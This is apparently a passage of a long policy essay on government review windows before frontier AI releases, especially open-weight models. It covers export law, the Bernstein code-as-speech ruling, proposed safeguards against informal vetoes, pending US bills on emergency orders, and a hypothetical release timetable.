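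A hospital that wanted GPT-5.6 on 26 June would have had one advantage over those users, because OpenAI announced that it was limiting the model at the government's request. But the restriction ended within two weeks, long before any court would have ruled. The hospital would also have needed to prove that the government had threatened OpenAI, and a polite request to a company keen to cooperate might not amount to a threat.

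A developer is in a better position to sue but has more to lose. Anthropic fought the Pentagon's designation in court, but it negotiated over the export order, and both models were available again in under three weeks. Suing over the order would have meant asking a judge to overrule the department it was negotiating with.

Speech cases also help a developer only if the government is suppressing speech. Otherwise, the developer's main argument is that officials lack authority from Congress. As Just Security notes, Executive Order 14409 cites no statute, and mandatory licensing would need one. Courts would probably stop an agency that announced a licence requirement based only on the order. But a developer usually can't bring an ordinary administrative lawsuit until an agency has taken a final action with legal effects, and a phone call asking for two more weeks has no legal effect.

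Even a formal export order is difficult to challenge. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) explained that courts almost never reviewed export licensing decisions unless the challenge raised a constitutional claim. The 2018 export law still exempts them from ordinary administrative review, though a company can argue that the department has exceeded its powers. According to War on the Rocks, the software company Legion argued in a lawsuit, filed in June and later dropped, that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest."

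### How export rules treat published weights

The export exemption for widely disseminated software covers unclassified software and technology that the public can obtain and share without restriction. Weights on a public website under a permissive licence would ordinarily qualify. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

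The legal position is less clear before the weights are published. A developer would argue that posting them takes them outside the export rules, so it never needs a licence. The Commerce Department could reply that the exemption begins only once the public has the weights, and that sending unpublished weights abroad is an export. Nobody appears to have tested this in court for model weights.

If the department is right, an export order would be far harsher on open weights than on a hosted model. A host that could check nationality could keep serving Americans, but anyone can copy published weights abroad, so a ban on exporting them would amount to a ban on publishing them.

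The department could also change the exemption. In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote a rule to control the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it did not cover published weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so no entry on the control list now covers weights, according to the essay in the Harvard Law Review. But since 2020 the regulations have controlled some computer files for making guns even after somebody posts them online. Officials could write a similar exception for dangerous weights. They would normally have to publish it, so developers would at least know what the rule was.

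### What *Bernstein* settled about code as speech

Any such exception would revive a dispute from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The government told him he needed an export licence. The rules treated posting encryption software online as an export unless the poster took adequate precautions to keep it from going abroad, and the usual exemption for publicly available software didn't cover encryption.

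In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The First Amendment therefore limited the government's power to require a licence before publication, even though source code can also operate a computer. The court rejected the licensing rules because they let officials refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security and foreign policy, with no firm time limit and no court review.

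The ruling was much narrower than the claim that code is speech, which people often cite it for. The majority wrote that it did "not hold that all software is expressive," and it expressed no opinion on object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says the court denied that object code is speech, which misreads the opinion. Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought that most people export encryption code for what it does, not to discuss it.

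The decision isn't binding either. The court withdrew it later in 1999, after agreeing to rehear the case before a larger panel (IT Law Wiki, *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*). The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the larger panel never ruled. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code can do.

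### Whether weights are speech

Weights look more like object code than like Snuffle. Mark and Scher argue that nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one, and that weights instruct a machine rather than communicate ideas between people. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights those algorithms produce. In February 2026, a federal appeals court lent this view some support in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a case about files for 3D-printed guns. The court held that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose, and that judges must consider each case's facts and context.

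The EFF, a digital rights group that backed challenges to the encryption rules, argues that restricting AI models raises the same speech concerns. The argument has some merit because researchers publish weights so that others can check their results and study how a model works. A court might therefore treat a university's small research model differently from a company's flagship product, even though both are lists of numbers. The paper and source code that come with a model have a much stronger claim to protection as speech than its weights do.

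Even if weights count as speech, the government may still be able to regulate them. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow licensing for open releases with proper safeguards, and note that judges have often upheld rules aimed at what software does. The US consultation window would fall well short on those safeguards if officials made it a condition of publishing weights.

| Safeguard | Encryption rules in *Bernstein* | The US window, if it became compulsory |
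|---|---|---|
| Clear standard | Vague grounds of national security and foreign policy | Classified benchmark and an unpublished framework |
| Short, fixed time limit | 90 days, but no limit once officials referred a case to the president | 30 days for government access, with no limit on designation or the partner stage |
| Prompt court review | None | None in the order |
| Government must justify refusal | The court didn't decide whether this was necessary | No such duty in the order |

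### Whether open-weight developers are easier to pressure

An open-weight developer is much harder to pressure once the weights are public, because officials can punish the company but can't withdraw the model. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the order to Anthropic, promoting it as a model that any business could download and run on its own hardware. Training a model takes far longer than a day, so the order probably influenced the marketing more than the decision to publish, but it still gave customers a reason to prefer a model that no government could withdraw.

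Before publication, an open-weight developer may be easier to pressure, partly because it can't settle for a limited release as OpenAI did. Officials also know they have only one chance to stop the weights getting out, so they may act earlier and on weaker evidence than they would with a hosted model. The developer has the unusual advantage of being able to end the argument by uploading the files, but officials who feared a sudden upload would have more reason to send a formal order immediately than to keep talking.

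How easily officials can pressure a developer also depends on its other business. Nvidia publishes model weights but makes most of its money from chips, some of which need export licences. Suppose it would lose $2 million by delaying a model for three weeks, and feared losing $1 billion elsewhere if it ignored an objection. It would wait if it thought the chance of the larger loss was above 0.2%. For a developer facing the same $1 billion risk that would lose $40 million in sales by waiting, the threshold would be 4%. A start-up with no chip sales or federal contracts has less for officials to threaten, though it may not be able to afford lawyers.

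For now, the Trump administration supports American open-weight models, and no request to hold one back appears to have become public. That could change quickly if an American developer were about to publish a model as capable as Mythos 5, since the Commerce Department can send another letter without waiting for a new framework.

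## Rules that would keep the window from becoming a veto

A government that has promised not to forbid releases can still delay one by answering late, asking for more time or hinting that the developer will face trouble on other matters. Seven safeguards would make this harder: automatic expiry, a limit on extensions, written requests, separation of testers from enforcement officials, a ban on retaliation, published statistics and court review. Executive Order 14409 includes only part of the first safeguard, automatic expiry, because its 30-day cap applies only to the government's own access.

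### Expiry and extensions

Automatic expiry protects a developer from a government that never replies. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law that includes it. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would test the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but it couldn't block a release. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded to them.

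Officials could get around an expiry date by disputing when the window opened. They might announce on day 28 that the developer's submission was incomplete and restart the count. To prevent this, the window could open on the day testers can first run the model, and testers could have two or three days to report anything missing.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposal, also points out that automatic permission would make the requirement weakest when the testers were busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. This objection is stronger for open weights than for hosted models, because a host can still act on a late result. More money would make missed deadlines rarer. According to Khan, a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and the main constraints at that level would be the cost of expert staff and of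 classified computing.

A single extension of perhaps 14 days seems a reasonable compromise. Without a limit, officials could keep renewing the wait until the developer gave up. They could still evade the limit by asking the developer to volunteer more time, or by treating a retrained version as a new model. Volunteered days should count towards the 14, and a developer that retrains its model to fix a problem shouldn't have to restart the wait.

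### Written requests and separate enforcers

Officials should make requests in writing, because outsiders still can't check either side's account of what the government asked Anthropic to do before the Fable 5 order. Each request would name the official, describe the evidence, cite any legal authority, give an end date and state that the developer may refuse.

The obvious way for officials to get around this rule is to telephone the developer. They could be required to confirm every call in writing within a day, but a developer that wants their goodwill may not complain if they don't. It may even prefer a call, because a written warning could help someone who later sues the developer, unless Congress gives such warnings legal protection.

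Separating testing from enforcement would also address developers' fear that sharing a model will lead to export restrictions. The Atlantic Council proposes that CAISI test models and that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau restrict them only after a written CAISI finding. It warns that companies may stop sharing information if their disclosures can trigger enforcement.

The weakness of this plan is that CAISI and the bureau both answer to the Commerce Secretary, who could hear about a test result in a meeting and act on it. Complete separation would also be dangerous, because testers who find that a model can shut down a power grid must be able to tell someone who can act. A rule could let testers pass on only written findings above a published severity level and require them to send the developer a copy.

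### Protecting a developer that refuses

A ban on retaliation would stop agencies from cancelling contracts, opening investigations or denying licences because a developer had released a model over an objection. That motive would be hard to prove. Whistleblower laws often handle this problem by shifting the burden of proof, an approach Khan mentions for AI company employees who report dangers. Congress could extend it to developers. If an agency acted against a developer within a year of the developer's refusal to heed an objection, the agency would have to prove it would have acted anyway.

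Government purchasing needs a more careful rule. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that haven't had a recognised safety evaluation. This would be fair to an open-weight developer if the only requirement were that the evaluation had taken place. Requiring the developer to follow the testers' advice as well would punish it for refusing.

Published statistics would let outsiders apply the five tests of de facto licensing to more than the two cases from June. Twice a year, the government could report how many models it examined, how often it objected, how many developers released anyway, and how far releases slipped past their planned dates. Officials could keep the numbers low by leaving out informal requests, so developers should send their own counts to an auditor, who would compare them with the government's. Khan puts the number of frontier laboratories at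 roughly five, so readers could often guess which company a figure described. Publishing the figures six months late would reduce the commercial harm.

Court review is of little use if the ruling comes after the planned release date. Officials could also withdraw a request the day before a hearing and make a new one a week later. A statute could let developers challenge any written request for delay and require a judge, who could review classified evidence in private, to rule within seven days. Even then, few companies would want to sue a government they depend on over a nonbinding request, so court review would probably do more to restrain formal orders.

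### What the bills in Congress would do

The *FRONTIER Act* and the *AI Kill Switch Act*, two US House bills introduced on 23 July 2026, would give emergency powers over AI models to the Commerce Secretary and the Secretary of Homeland Security, respectively. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would instead require developers to give the NSA access to a model at least 21 days before it enters commerce. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, Warner's bill wouldn't require approval or force developers to reduce the risks that testers found.

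| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Secure AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before release | None; a public report by the day of release | None | At least 21 days of NSA access |
| What allows an order to stop a model | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident outside structured testing | No approval power |
| How long an order lasts | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No end date | Not applicable |
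| Court review | After the first stage, except for constitutional claims | Within 60 days of the order, a developer can ask an appeals court to review it | Not applicable |
| Open weights | Covered | Mostly outside, unless a large company hosts the model | Covered if publishing weights counts as entering commerce |

The FRONTIER Act addresses open weights most clearly. It defines deployment as making a model available for others to use, modify or copy. It also lists releasing weights as a change that can require a new report, so a developer that hosted a model first and published the weights later would probably owe two reports. But the bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about five times as many as the largest Chinese models have used. The Commerce Department could raise that threshold but not lower it, even if later models became just as dangerous with less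 computing power.

One clause would suit defender early access because it would let a developer that deployed a model confidentially for security reasons delay its public report until the general release. The developer would still have to send the report to the Commerce Department by the time of the confidential deployment. Officials would learn about the model no later than the defenders did, but wouldn't get access to it.

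The AI Kill Switch Act applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. This definition appears to exclude companies that only publish weights. Homeland Security would have to update the definition every year and consider how developers make their weights available, so it could extend the rules to companies that only publish weights.

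An older Senate bill would make developers that use more than 10^26 operations join a federal evaluation programme, and it counts releasing open-source systems as deployment, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

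### A grave finding on day 29

Suppose testers discover on day 29 of a 30-day window that a model can take over a common type of pump controller without human help, and nobody has a patch. If the government has no veto, the testers can warn the developer, the controller's maker and the water companies. They can also extend the window if they have an extension left. If they don't, the developer can still publish the weights on day 31.

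An emergency power could prevent that. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order the same day on a preliminary judgement, without first hearing the developer if the danger was too imminent. The model would have to pose a risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Many serious software flaws would not meet this threshold. The power in the AI Kill Switch Act couldn't be used, because the testers found the danger in a structured test and no incident had happened.

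A FRONTIER Act order would have to come before publication, because it binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, but not a stranger who has already downloaded the files. Computer Weekly reports that British MPs have backed an amendment that would let the government turn off data centres and AI models in an emergency. That power could stop a large British host from running an open-weight model, but it couldn't remove a copy from a laptop in another country.

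The drawback of an emergency power is that it makes every earlier request more forceful. Suppose officials ask a developer to wait *r* days, and the developer believes that an order would last *m* days. If every day of delay costs the same and agreeing removes the risk of an order, the developer should agree whenever it thinks the chance of an order is above

*r* / *m*

Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order followed by one final order could last 135 days. A developer asked to wait 14 days should agree if it thinks there is more than about a 10% chance of an order if it refuses. If an order could last only 30 days, the threshold would be 47%. A short limit on emergency orders therefore weakens the implied threat behind ordinary requests, even if officials never issue an order.

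### A pure window or a window with an emergency power

A pure window keeps the government's role simple, because officials can only examine the model and comment. But they keep their existing powers, such as those under the export law they used against Anthropic. Without a new emergency power, they would probably rely on an existing one that Congress didn't design for AI models.

The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress may need to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models, with safeguards. It wants any restriction, including those on open-weight models, to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override, whatever law officials rely on. For open weights, this seems better than a consultation window alone, because no later action can undo publication.

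The FRONTIER Act contains several of these safeguards. The secretary must tell Congress about an order within three days, describe what would end it, and put its factual basis in writing before making it final. The bill would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any action taken for that reason outside the procedure. But officials could avoid this rule by giving a different reason, such as the danger that a foreign military might use the model.

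The bill is weaker on independence and speed. The secretary who issues a provisional order also decides the developer's appeal, or appoints the person who hears it. Except for constitutional claims, no court can review the order until it becomes final, which may take 45 days, longer than the entire 30-day window. The Atlantic Council's version is stricter. It requires officials to notify Congress within 48 hours, and the order expires after 30 days unless they have new evidence.

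### An illustrative timetable

If a patch takes 20 days to produce, a flaw found after day 10 of a 30-day consultation window can't be patched before the window closes. If testers are equally likely to find a flaw on any day, two thirds of their findings will come too late. A gap between the end of government testing and publication would leave time to patch more of them.

The timetable below is hypothetical and does not come from any law or agreement. It assumes that a statute requires the wait but gives nobody an ordinary veto, and that the model is clearly more capable than any the public can already download. Day 0 is the first day testers can run the model.

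| Day | Developer | Government | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | Must give notice of the model and its planned publication date; may propose defenders | May name testers and suggest other defenders | May apply for access and set up accounts |
| 0 | Must open hosted access, including to a version without refusals, and announce the publication date | May start testing | Makers of widely used software may start looking for flaws |
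| 15 | May begin retraining if the results are bad | Must send its serious findings so far in writing | May release patches as they become ready |
| 30 | May accept or reject the government's advice | Must stop testing, or give written reasons for one 14-day extension | Hospitals, utilities and other operators may start using the model |
| 60 | May publish the weights if there was no extension, even if the government hasn't replied | May warn the public | May keep installing patches |
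| 74 | May publish the weights if there was an extension | May warn the public | May keep installing patches |
| Any day before publication | May challenge an emergency order in court at once | A separate official may stop publication for 30 days on a written finding | May keep their access during the order |

A flaw found on day 29 would now leave 31 days before publication. Under the patching curve assumed in the earlier comparison of window lengths, producing the patch would take 20 of those days, and operators would have protected about 31% of machines by day 60. The extension would raise that share to about 57%. These figures apply only to flaws that operators treat as emergencies.

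The window should end early if the weights leak or somebody publishes an equally capable model. The developer can give notice while training is still under way, so in practice it would wait 60 days, not 90.

### Objections from developers

Sixty days is longer than the recent median gap between a leading laboratory's major releases, so a rival could overtake an open-weight model before anyone was allowed to download it. The developer could recover some income by selling hosted access, with safeguards, from about day 30. Attackers could then use the model too, but the developer could monitor them and close their accounts.

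Smaller companies could find the cost harder to bear than the delay. Khan calls compulsory audits and evaluations a "tollbooth" for start-ups that reach the frontier, and argues that the burden depends on where the threshold is set and who pays. The government could pay for the testing and the secure computers, and exempt models that only match what people can already download. A start-up would still lose some engineering time. That seems reasonable if its model is more dangerous than anything already public, but not if officials set the threshold so low that ordinary models need testing.

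Developers also worry about competition from countries without a window. Ending the wait once an equally capable model is public addresses most of this concern, but it doesn't help a developer that loses customers during the 60 days to a slightly weaker foreign model that is available immediately.

### Objections from safety advocates

Safety advocates can reply that testing achieves little if the developer can ignore the results. Khan notes that liability after a catastrophe can't undo it, and that incident reporting doesn't suit open weights because the developer can't see how people use them. Anthropic has proposed a system modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse releases that fail its tests. Only the power to block would work for open models, because released weights can't be recalled.

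A general power to block releases would be a licensing system, and the tests may not be good enough to support one. According to Khan, experts still don't agree on how to measure even cyber and biological capabilities. An emergency power limited to grave, documented dangers would rely less on the tests than a requirement that every model pass them.

A harder objection is that some dangers remain after an order expires. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, defenders can't patch the problem in 30 days, and the developer may not be able to train that skill out of the model. The Atlantic Council's rule would then let the developer publish unless officials found new evidence, even though the old evidence was still correct. The FRONTIER Act handles this case better, because the secretary can renew an order for another 90 days by making a new finding based on current facts. But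 the act doesn't limit how many times an order can be renewed, so an emergency order could become a permanent ban. Congress could require a judge to approve each renewal after the first, and require officials to prove that the danger remained.
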